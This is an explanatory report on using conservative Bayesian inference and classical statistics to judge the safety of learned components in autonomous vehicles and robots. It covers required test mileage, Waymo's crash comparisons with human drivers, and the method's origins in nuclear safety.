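# Conservative Bayesian inference for judging the safety of learned components in autonomous vehicles and robots

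## What must be shown before a learned component is trusted with safety?

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a statistical method for working out how much confidence in a system's safety its operating record can justify. Researchers first applied it to conventional safety-critical systems, such as the protection systems of nuclear plants, and later extended it to autonomous vehicles. These vehicles are hard to assess because much of their software is learned, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The object detector that finds pedestrians in a camera image is a learned component. The planner that picks the vehicle's path is often learned too, and the safety monitor, which checks the planner's proposals and can override them, may be as well.

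### Verification without a specification

Engineers usually decide whether to trust safety software by specifying what it must do and checking that it does it. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, follows this approach. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the standard requires evidence about individual software components as well as the whole system. That evidence includes a specification of the software's safety requirements, verification of each unit and of the units together, and tests of the embedded software.

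A pedestrian detector has no complete specification to check against. "Detect every pedestrian" states the goal but does not define which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. Developers train a network because they cannot write that rule down. The training examples stand in for the specification, but they cover only a sample of what the vehicle will meet. Inspecting the software also helps less than usual, because a reviewer cannot trace a missed pedestrian through millions of numerical weights to a specific fault. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) conclude that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance, so the safety argument has to rely more on evidence from operation.

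Operational testing only partly avoids the problem, because somebody must still judge whether each output was right. This is easy after a fatal crash but can be difficult for a monitor. Salako and Muhammad use the rule that the monitor should intervene if and only if following the planner's proposal would violate a safety condition fixed in advance. But a safe stop does not prove that braking was necessary, so an analyst has to work out from the logs what would have happened without it, usually by simulation, and the simulation may be wrong. Still, judging one case afterwards is much easier than writing a rule for all cases beforehand.

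### Failures per mile

The basic quantity in this field is the failure probability per mile (pfm), the unknown chance that a failure occurs in a mile of driving. The failure may be a death, a crash or some other event, and a pfm is meaningful only when that event is specified.

The usual benchmark for deaths is the 2013 fatality rate on American roads. *Traffic Safety Facts 2013 Data* (2015), from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports 32,719 deaths over 2,988 billion vehicle miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. RAND, an American policy research organisation, used this figure in a widely cited study of how far a vehicle must drive to demonstrate its safety. Zhao and colleagues kept it so that they could compare results, and write it as a pfm of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Strictly, this is a rate of deaths, not the probability of a fatal crash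 in a given mile. Some crashes kill several people, so NHTSA's count of fatal crashes that year is lower, at 30,057, or about 1.01 per 100 million miles. The difference is small compared with the factors of ten or a hundred that are typical in safety arguments.

The figure is still about right, partly by luck. The American rate rose to 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021, then fell. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) projects 36,640 deaths for 2025, a rate of 1.10, down from 1.19 the year before. The newest official estimate, in NHTSA's November 2026 release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026. That rate is not directly comparable with a full-year rate because the second half tends to be worse. In 2025, the estimate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10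 for the full year.

An average of this kind is a lenient standard in some respects. Crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers accounted for 31% of the 2013 deaths, and motorcyclists for 14%, with some overlap between the two groups. A driverless car that matched the average would probably drive less safely than a sober person in a modern car. Rates also vary by state, with 2025 projections ranging from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so a company that tests in one state and compares its results with the national average may make its vehicle look much safer or much less safe than it is.

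### Independent trials, and the conditions behind them

To infer the pfm from a count of failures, an assessor needs a model of how failures arise. Most of this literature uses the independent-trials model, or Bernoulli process, in which each mile has the same probability x of a failure, whatever happened in the other miles. The chance of n miles without a failure is then (1 − x)ⁿ. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold, but defend it as an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. It fits best when the software is final and the driving conditions are statistically steady. Vehicles under test rarely meet either condition for long, because developers keep updating them.

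"Steady" refers to the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in use. Suppose a detector fails once in a million decisions in dry daylight and once in 10,000 in rain at night. If rainy nights supply 1% of its decisions, its overall failure probability is about 2 in a million. If they supply 20%, it is about 21 in a million. The same software is then about ten times more likely to fail, so a failure probability describes a system under a particular operational profile.

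The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the makers designed the vehicle to drive itself, and for which they make the safety claim, such as certain streets, below a certain speed and outside heavy snow. The profile describes how often different conditions occur within the ODD, so two cities can both lie within a vehicle's ODD and have quite different profiles. An assessor may narrow the conditions much further for a single component. One of Salako and Muhammad's examples covers only dry urban daylight, at intersections with traffic signals, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one software version.

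### A component is not a vehicle

A component's reliability is more naturally measured per decision than per mile. Salako and Muhammad use the probability of failure per classification, where a classification is one input to the software and the answer it returns. In their worked example, a monitor makes 50,000 classifications and gets four wrong.

Whether any of the four would hurt somebody depends on the rest of the vehicle. In the architecture that Salako and Muhammad describe, a main channel senses the surroundings, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a movement. A second channel, the monitor, checks the proposal. A selector then accepts it, rejects it or hands control to a fallback that brings the vehicle to a minimal-risk state. If a detector in the main channel misses a pedestrian, no harm follows as long as the monitor catches the error. If the monitor passes an unsafe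 proposal, both channels have failed, but the pedestrian may still step back in time. A vehicle can also crash while all its learned components are working properly, for example because a tyre bursts.

The two kinds of claim can differ greatly. A monitor that gives ten answers a second in a car travelling at 30 miles per hour gives 1,200 answers a mile. If one answer in a million is wrong, the monitor errs about once every 830 miles. American driving results in about one death per 92 million miles. For the car to match that rate, no more than about one monitor error in 110,000 could cause a death, even if nothing else on the car ever caused one.

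A claim about a component is easier to test than one about the whole vehicle, but harder to use. A test drive of a few thousand miles yields millions of decisions. These are far from independent, though, because consecutive decisions concern the same street and often the same pedestrian (Salako and Muhammad call the independence assumption approximate at best). Someone also still has to show how wrong answers lead to injuries. A whole-vehicle pfm measures the harm directly, but it takes many miles to learn anything about it.

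### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with degrees of belief about the unknown failure probability and revises them as data come in.

A driverless tractor works on a fenced site. To keep things simple, only two possibilities exist: the design is sound and fails on average once in 10,000 miles, or it is flawed and fails once in 1,000. Before any test the assessor thinks the two equally likely. These starting probabilities are the *prior*. The tractor then covers 2,000 miles without a failure. The *likelihood* is the probability of that record under each possibility: 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or 0.82, for a sound design and 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 0.135, for a flawed one. Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood and dividing by the total gives the *posterior*:

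(0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.135) = 0.86

The assessor is now 86% confident that the design is sound. Other starting points, or a single failure during the test, lead elsewhere.

| Prior probability that the design is sound | After 2,000 miles, no failure | After 2,000 miles, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 6% |
| 50% | 86% | 38% |
| 90% | 98% | 84% |

In a real assessment, the pfm could take any value between 0 and 1, so the prior is a distribution over that whole range. For k failures in n miles, the likelihood of a value x is xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the procedure is otherwise the same. The assessor picks a claimed bound, p, that the vehicle's pfm must not exceed. The posterior confidence, c, is the probability, given the data, that the true pfm is at or below p.

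### Two things that "95% confidence" can mean

Classical (frequentist) statistics uses no prior, and its "confidence" describes the test procedure. Having 95% classical confidence in a bound means that a system worse than the bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time. On the fenced site, a tractor that averages at least one failure per 1,000 miles has at most a 13.5% chance of completing 2,000 miles without a failure. The test therefore gives 86.5% classical confidence that the tractor fails less often than once per 1,000 miles. This is close to the 86% above only because that calculation used the even prior, as the other rows of the table show.

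A regulator might test 100 tractor designs, of which 95 are flawed and 5 are sound, and approve each one that completes 2,995 miles without a failure, the distance at which classical confidence reaches 95%. On average, nearly five flawed designs and fewer than four sound ones will pass. More than half of the approved designs will then be flawed, even though each has 95% classical confidence behind it. The 95% is the share of flawed designs that the test stops, not the share of approved designs that are sound.

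Posterior confidence is the probability that this design is safe enough, which is presumably what the regulator cares about. However, it depends on the prior, and an optimistic developer can choose a very favorable one. Classical confidence has the advantage that nobody's optimism can raise it. Zhao and colleagues describe the two meanings of "confidence" as radically different, but compare them because people base decisions on both.

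### Why the prior matters so much for road deaths

With plenty of data, a debatable prior does little harm because the data outweigh it. But fatal crashes are so rare that the prior still matters after millions of miles. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Suppose that a vehicle covers 20 million miles without a death. A vehicle exactly as safe as the 2013 average would manage this 80% of the time, and one a hundred times safer would manage it 99.8% of the time. An assessor who initially considered these two safety levels equally likely would now assign a 55% probability to the safer one. Ten times the distance, again without a death, would raise that to about 90%, provided that the vehicle and its surroundings had not changed along the way.

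When the data contain few or no failures, the shape of the prior strongly affects the answer, and hardly anyone can justify a complete shape. Assessors often choose a distribution that looks plausible or makes the algebra easy. Zhao and colleagues object that this adds assumptions the assessor never meant to make, and that with so few failures the conclusion may be seriously sensitive to them.

An assessor can often defend only some features of a prior distribution, not all of it. Developers aim at an engineering goal, ε, stricter than the claimed bound. In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the bound is the human rate and the goal is a hundred times lower, 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The assessor may have grounds, such as a simple and well-verified safety monitor, for some prior confidence, θ, that the vehicle meets this goal. The assessor also sets a floor, p_l, which is the smallest failure probability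 they consider possible. The example uses 10⁻¹⁵ rather than zero because tyres and engines can fail catastrophically however good the software is.

CBI takes a few such beliefs and considers every prior distribution consistent with them. It then reports the posterior confidence under whichever of these is least favourable to the safety claim.

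## How much failure-free driving do classical statistics require?

For a vehicle that has not yet failed, the classical calculation takes only a few lines. Under the independent-trials model, a vehicle exactly at the claimed bound p completes n miles without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and a worse one is less likely to. To reach classical confidence c, the tester picks a distance long enough to bring this probability down to 1 − c:

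(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c, so n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − c) is −3.0, so the required distance is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation is close even at p = 0.1. Showing that a robot fails in fewer than one trial in ten takes 29 successes in a row, and 3/p gives 30.

The RAND study *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula to the American fatality rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. At 95% confidence, a fleet needs to drive 275 million miles without a death. The distance falls to 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, and rises to 422 million at 99%. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Testing against the rates of more common events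 takes far less driving. The same formula gives 3.9 million miles for the human rate of reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and 1.6 million for reported crashes (190 per 100 million).

### Allowing for failures

A failure-free test often rejects good vehicles. A vehicle twice as safe as the human average still expects 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it has only a 22% chance of finishing without one. The tester can instead decide beforehand to tolerate k failures, and drive far enough that a vehicle at the bound would have a 5% chance of k or fewer. Kalra and Paddock give the exact binomial formula in a footnote to RAND's own edition of the study. For rare failures it reduces to an equation in m = np, the number of failures that a vehicle at the bound would expect:

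e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2 + … + mᵏ/k!) = 0.05

The solutions are m = 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one and 6.30 for two. Dividing by p gives the distance.

| Deaths allowed | Distance needed | Miles at the human fatality rate | Chance that a vehicle twice as safe passes | Chance that a vehicle ten times as safe passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 275 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 435 million | 31% | 92% |
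| 2 | 6.3/p | 578 million | 39% | 97% |

If the test allows one death, it must be 160 million miles longer. A vehicle ten times safer than the average driver will then very probably pass, but one that is only twice as safe will still usually fail.

### RAND's five billion miles

The most quoted number from the RAND study after 275 million is 4.97 billion miles, and it answers a different question. Kalra and Paddock suppose that a fleet is truly 20% safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.09. They then work out how far it must drive before its record would be expected to show, with 95% confidence, that it is safer than human drivers at all. Writing H for the human rate and λ for the fleet's true rate, their formula is

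n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

where 1.645 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. Over 4.97 billion miles such a fleet expects about 43 deaths, against 54 at the human rate, and a gap of 11 is just large enough to be convincing. The claim being tested is still "better than the human rate". Nobody shows that the fleet is 20% better.

Even then, the fleet has only a 50% chance of passing, since its count is as likely to be above 43 as below. For an 80% chance, it must drive 11.3 billion miles. If its true advantage is 5% rather than 20%, it must drive 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock add that these distances are optimistic, because they are based on the assumptions that the human rate is known and constant and that the vehicles stay the same throughout.

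This matters for comparisons with CBI because in two cases Zhao and colleagues understate the mileage that the classical method requires. They list 4.97 billion miles for showing that the pfm is at most 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ after 43 deaths, which is a stricter claim than RAND's. The exact bound requires about 6.4 billion. For showing that the pfm is at most 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ after a single death, they list 243 million miles, which is just the distance over which a vehicle with that rate averages one death. The exact bound requires 1.15 billion.

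### Looking at the data more than once

All these distances are calculated for a tester who chooses the test in advance and judges the result once. In practice, a company monitors its driving record as it accumulates and can make its claim whenever the results look good.

Suppose a vehicle is exactly as dangerous as the bound allows. The company checks at 275 million miles and claims success if nobody has died. Otherwise it drives on to 435 million miles and claims success if there has been only one death. If there have been more, it checks again at 578 million miles and claims success if there have been only two. Each check has a 5% chance of passing this vehicle, but the chance of passing at least one is 9.4%. With no limit on the number of checks, the vehicle is certain to pass eventually, because at some point its death count will by chance be far enough below the expected number.

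A sequential rule sets a higher bar so that the tester may look at any time. One simple version, descended from the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two hypotheses, for example that the vehicle is ten times safer than the bound and that it is exactly at the bound. After k deaths in n miles, the first makes the record more probable than the second by a factor of

(1/10)ᵏ × e^(0.9pn)

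The company may claim success once this factor reaches 20. However often the company checks, a vehicle whose true fatality rate is at or above the bound has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching that threshold. With the bound set at the human fatality rate, the rule requires 305 million miles with no deaths, 540 million with one and 775 million with two. Being able to check at any time therefore adds 11% to the required driving if nobody dies and about a third after two deaths. The company must also choose its "ten times safer" hypothesis sensibly, because a fleet that is only slightly better than human drivers may never reach the threshold.

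### Targets that testing cannot reach

Two 1993 papers argued that no feasible amount of testing is enough for some systems. Both discussed the aviation requirement that a critical system should fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than three centuries.

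Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered redundancy, the usual proposal for avoiding such long tests. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and both must fail together to cause harm, multiplying their failure probabilities gives a very small probability of harm, but the multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently. Separately written programs can fail on the same difficult inputs, and measuring how often they do so takes as long as testing the complete system. The same objection applies to a vehicle whose learned planner and safety monitor both perform poorly in fog.

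Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* uses Bayesian reasoning to argue that an assessor who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t hours without a failure, should give the system only an even chance of surviving another t hours. A test therefore supports predictions over a period about as long as the test itself. Anyone who predicts a billion hours without failure after a thousand-hour test must get nearly all of their confidence from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good development practice, experience with earlier products or formal proof could provide that much.

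Human driving is a much easier target than the aviation figure. At 30 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per three million hours, which is about 300 times more lenient. A large fleet can test this rate. An engineering goal a hundred times stricter than human driving requires 27.5 billion failure-free miles, which is again infeasible.

### How far the fleets have driven

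When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's programme, which became Waymo, had 55 vehicles and about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At the fleet's rate of roughly four million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July. The objection that such a distance would take too long therefore no longer applies to the largest operator. Kalra and Paddock's main point, that nobody could drive it before releasing the vehicles, still holds, since Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying the public. The miles also span many software versions, so they are not evidence about a single unchanging system.

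Waymo first compared its cars with human drivers using small samples, and has repeatedly updated the comparison with more data. Kusano and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version, which covers 56.7 million miles, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, it found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% at 220 million. The current figure is 95%.

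The method tries to make Waymo's crash records comparable with those of human drivers. Waymo must report even minor crashes to NHTSA, while human drivers often do not report theirs to the police. Waymo therefore concentrates on outcomes that are less likely to go unreported. For the human rates, it uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them go unreported, but does not adjust the rates for other outcomes. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

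| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo calculates exact 95% fixed-sample intervals for these rates, which assume that the data are analyzed only once. The gaps are so large that repeated updates make little difference to the overall result. When the gap is wide, a few events can be enough, as the last row shows. The published percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The exact bound for three failures is 7.75/n, or 0.029 per million miles, which is less than a seventh of the human rate. The results for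 some individual crash types remain unclear. For example, Waymo had 9 head-on collisions with an airbag deployment against 13 expected, and it does not mark the difference as statistically significant.

### An outside check, and what crash counts miss

The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) addressed the reporting problem by reading each crash description and asking whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles, they answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

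Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, it is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, but that result rests on two crashes. For crashes with cyclists, the ratio was 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69), so Waymo could be anything from much safer to much more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's later and larger count, 9 injury crashes with cyclists against 65 expected, is far more informative.

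Because two such different methods agree, reporting habits are unlikely to explain the result. Teoh and colleagues give reasons for caution, however. Their judgements were subjective, although they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. In 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo car was empty, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and no mileage figures exist to correct for this. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so nobody can make the same comparison for them.

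Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, objects to using a single per-mile rate at all, because it ignores the operational profile.

Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car asked a remote assistant whether the signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). There was no crash, so the event isn't counted in the table above. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and the human benchmark omits such events too.

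### Deaths

Waymo's main results group deaths under "serious injury or worse" instead of listing them separately. At most three of the crashes it counts there were therefore fatal, plus any for which it had not yet obtained a police report. Waymo counts only crashes in which something struck one of its cars that was not parked, regardless of fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August 2026 in which another car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. Dallas is not among the five cities and August is after the period covered, but the same crash in Phoenix in May would have counted.

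This small number and the choice of benchmark determine whether 271.3 million miles are enough to show a lower fatality rate than that of human drivers. RAND's benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles is a rate of deaths, whereas a fleet operator counts how many of its own vehicles were in fatal crashes. In the matching human rate, a fatal crash between two cars counts as two involvements. Teoh and colleagues' data, which cover non-freeway driving in the cities they studied, include 4,895 such involvements over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. The exact bound gives the following classical confidence that Waymo's rate is below each benchmark.

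| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Against 1.09 per 100 million miles | Against 2.2 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.8% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 79% | 98% |
| 2 | 57% | 94% |
| 3 | 34% | 85% |

The second benchmark is fairer, though it leaves out Atlanta and lacks Waymo's adjustment for where in each city the cars drive. The fleet passes it at 95% confidence with one fatal crash and narrowly misses with two. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers, because a fleet with the human rate would have had none about a third of the time. Showing that the fleet is a hundred times safer than the national average would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, or more than 130 years at its pace in the spring of 2026.

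## How does conservative Bayesian inference find the worst case?

An assessor considers it 10% likely that a vehicle meets an engineering goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, one hundredth of the human rate. Bayes' rule needs a complete prior, so the assessor makes the seemingly neutral choice to spread the other 90% evenly over all higher rates up to 1. If the vehicle then drives 1,000 miles without a death, this prior gives 99% confidence that the vehicle is safer than human drivers.

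The even spread causes this absurd result because it places nearly all of the assessor's doubt on vehicles that kill somebody every few miles, which a short drive can rule out. If the 90% were placed just above the human rate instead, 1,000 miles would leave the confidence at 10%. Both priors are consistent with the one belief the assessor held, so the gap between 10% and 99% comes from how the 90% is spread, which the assessor made up.

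CBI removes the need to find a distribution that captures all of one's prior beliefs and nothing else. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes finding such a distribution as the usual difficulty.

### From a nuclear reactor to the road

The method grew out of discussions about Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor that regulators licensed in the early 1990s. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) describe the case in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The reactor's primary protection system ran on software. Such a system acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers measure its reliability by the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when needed. The original requirement was a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴, but the industry's experts could not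 agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that 10⁻³ was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and operational tests later supported it.

At one stage the experts seemed to argue that, because they were reasonably confident of a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴, they could treat 10⁻³ as the true value in calculations for the rest of the plant. Bishop and colleagues asked whether this is ever valid. They supposed that an expert states a single belief, for example 99% confidence that the pfd is at most y, and looked for the prior that makes failure on the next demand most likely.

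Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure per demand is at most y. Before any test, the worst prior puts 99% of its probability at y and the other 1% on a system that fails every time. More generally, if the expert's doubt is x, the worst prior gives a probability of failure on the next demand of x + y − xy, which is never smaller than x. An expert who wants to treat 10⁻³ as the true failure probability because they believe it is at most 10⁻⁴ therefore needs 99.91% confidence in that belief. Few experts could justify that much confidence, so the informal argument fails unless test results support it.

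Successful tests quickly improve the worst case. A system that fails every time cannot pass even one demand, so the doubtful 1% has to move to a pfd below 1. The worst case is then a system bad enough to matter but good enough to have passed the test. Strigini (2023) explains in a talk that after much safe operation, even a system that belongs to the unlucky 10% cannot be very bad. Bishop and colleagues calculated the following worst-case chances of failure on the next demand for an expert who states a belief that the pfd is at most 0.0005.

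| Demands handled without failure | Expert 90% confident beforehand | Expert 99% confident beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

Other researchers extended the approach within the same field. For example, *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) treated a system with two channels, one of which may be perfect. These early versions assumed a test without failures, because any failure of a nuclear protection system is serious. Vehicles do crash, so *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) allowed for failures in the record. It also calculated the posterior confidence that a claimed bound holds, instead of the chance of failure next time. The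 2020 study that supplied the vehicle examples in this report expands that paper.

### The theorem for vehicles

Write X for the unknown pfm. The assessor states two beliefs:

Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(X ≥ p_l) = 1

The first is the prior confidence that the vehicle meets the engineering goal, and the second is the floor. After k failures in n miles, the likelihood of a value x is L(x) = xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a claimed bound p above ε, the lowest posterior confidence compatible with the two beliefs is

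θL(x₁) / [θL(x₁) + (1 − θ)L(x₃)]

where x₁ lies between the floor and the goal, and x₃ lies at or beyond the claimed bound. In the worst case, then, only two vehicles are possible: a good one with failure probability x₁ and a bad one with failure probability x₃.

The driverless tractor on its fenced site was an example of this. Its prior allowed only two possibilities, a sound design and a flawed one. With a goal of 10⁻⁴ and a claimed bound of 10⁻³, that is the worst-case prior for a failure-free test. An assessor with 50% prior confidence in the goal can therefore be at least 86% confident of the bound after 2,000 miles without a failure, whatever the rest of the prior looks like.

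The proof starts from an arbitrary prior that satisfies the two beliefs and makes it worse in stages. The goal and the claimed bound divide the possible values into three ranges: up to ε, from ε to p, and above p. The posterior confidence depends only on how much probability the prior puts in each range and the average likelihood over that range. Because the likelihood varies smoothly, some single value in each range has this average likelihood. Moving all the range's probability to that value doesn't change the posterior confidence, so a three-point prior can replace any prior.

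The next step is to empty the middle point, which represents vehicles that miss the goal but still satisfy the claim. The assessor said only that a probability of 1 − θ lies somewhere above ε, so the worst case can move the middle point's share beyond p. This takes probability away from the claim and adds it to the alternative, which always lowers the posterior confidence.

The posterior confidence depends on the other two points through the ratio L(x₃)/L(x₁). It is lowest when the test record is as likely as possible for the bad vehicle and as unlikely as possible for the good one. Without failures, the likelihood (1 − x)ⁿ falls steadily as x grows, so the good vehicle belongs at ε, the least safe value that meets the goal, and the bad one just beyond p. With failures, the likelihood peaks at the observed failure rate, k/n, and falls on both sides.

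| Observed failure rate | Position of the good vehicle | Position of the bad vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, or no higher than the floor | ε | just above p |
| Between the floor and the goal | p_l or ε, whichever makes the record less likely | just above p |
| Between the goal and the claimed bound | p_l | just above p |
| Above the claimed bound | p_l | k/n |

After a death, the worst case usually puts the good vehicle's failure probability at the floor, because a death would be very unlikely if the vehicle were that safe. In Zhao and colleagues' example, it stays there until the fleet has driven 106 billion miles with only that death. The floor matters because, if the assessor allowed a failure probability of zero, a single failure would rule out the good vehicle, and the worst-case confidence would be zero however far the fleet drove afterwards.

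"Just above p" means that admissible priors can come as close as desired to the stated minimum but never reach it, because a vehicle exactly at the bound still satisfies the claim. The distinction makes no practical difference.

### How many failure-free miles?

Without failures, the odds on the good vehicle after n miles are θ(1 − ε)ⁿ to (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor reaches posterior confidence c when these odds equal c to 1 − c. Solving for n gives

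n = ln[θ(1 − c) / (c(1 − θ))] / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − ε)]

In Zhao and colleagues' example, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and c = 0.95, so the lower logarithm is −1.079 × 10⁻⁸.

With strong prior confidence (θ = 0.9), the upper logarithm is ln(0.045/0.095) ≈ −0.747, and the fleet must drive 69 million miles without a death. With weak prior confidence (θ = 0.1), it is ln(0.005/0.855) ≈ −5.14, and the required distance is 476 million miles. RAND's figure of 275 million miles lies between the two.

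Every 64 million miles without a death doubles the odds that the vehicle is the good one. An assessor with 90% prior confidence starts at 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, which takes slightly more than one doubling. An assessor with 10% starts at 1 to 9, so the odds must grow 171-fold, which takes more than seven doublings. The fourfold saving on RAND's distance therefore comes from the assessor's prior confidence.

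The strictness of the goal matters far less, as long as the goal is well below the bound. If the assessor had the same 90% confidence in a goal a thousand times better than human driving, the distance would fall only from 69.2 to 68.6 million miles, because a vehicle that met either goal would almost certainly have no deaths over that distance. Announcing a more ambitious goal therefore helps a developer only slightly, and does much more harm if the assessor is less confident that the vehicle meets it.

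Less demanding uses require relatively few failure-free miles. The 2019 paper gives the example of inspection robots on offshore rigs, with a goal of 10⁻⁴ and a claimed bound of 10⁻³. At 90% prior confidence, the formula requires 830 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 for the classical test.

### Claims stricter than the goal

Suppose the developer of the road vehicle wants to claim a pfm below ε, because the fleet has driven billions of miles without a death. The assessor gave a probability θ that the vehicle meets the goal, but didn't specify by how much. One admissible prior therefore puts all of θ exactly at ε. Under that prior, the claim that the pfm is below ε starts with probability zero, and it stays at zero after any amount of testing because Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities by likelihoods.

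Driving without a death leaves the worst-case confidence at θ even for the claim that the vehicle meets the goal itself. This is because the bad vehicle's death rate can be just above ε, where no test will ever distinguish it from a good vehicle at ε. Testing can in principle raise confidence in a slightly weaker claim, but the distances are enormous. At 90% prior confidence, a bound 10% above the goal would need 69 billion miles without a death. The classical method, by contrast, gives 95% confidence in the goal itself after 27.5 billion miles without a death.

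Zhao and colleagues call this a strength, because the conclusion never goes beyond the beliefs the assessor was willing to defend. Bishop and colleagues encountered the same limit in 2011 and were less comfortable with it. In their table, the worst-case chance of failure approaches 0.0005 but never falls below it. They thought that most experts, after seeing a very long record of success, would believe in a much lower value and would say that the single stated belief had left out some of what they thought.

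An expert can make the worst case less pessimistic by stating a second belief. This could be a belief about a much stricter bound, but Bishop and colleagues doubt that this would work well, because people are bad at judging such small probabilities. They prefer to ask how likely it is that the system has no faults at all. An engineer who has seen a very simple design and some formal verification may be able to answer that. For example, suppose an expert is 95% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0005, and 500 demands pass without a failure. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 0.00054. If the expert also considers it 50% likely that the system is fault-free, that chance drops to 0.00024.

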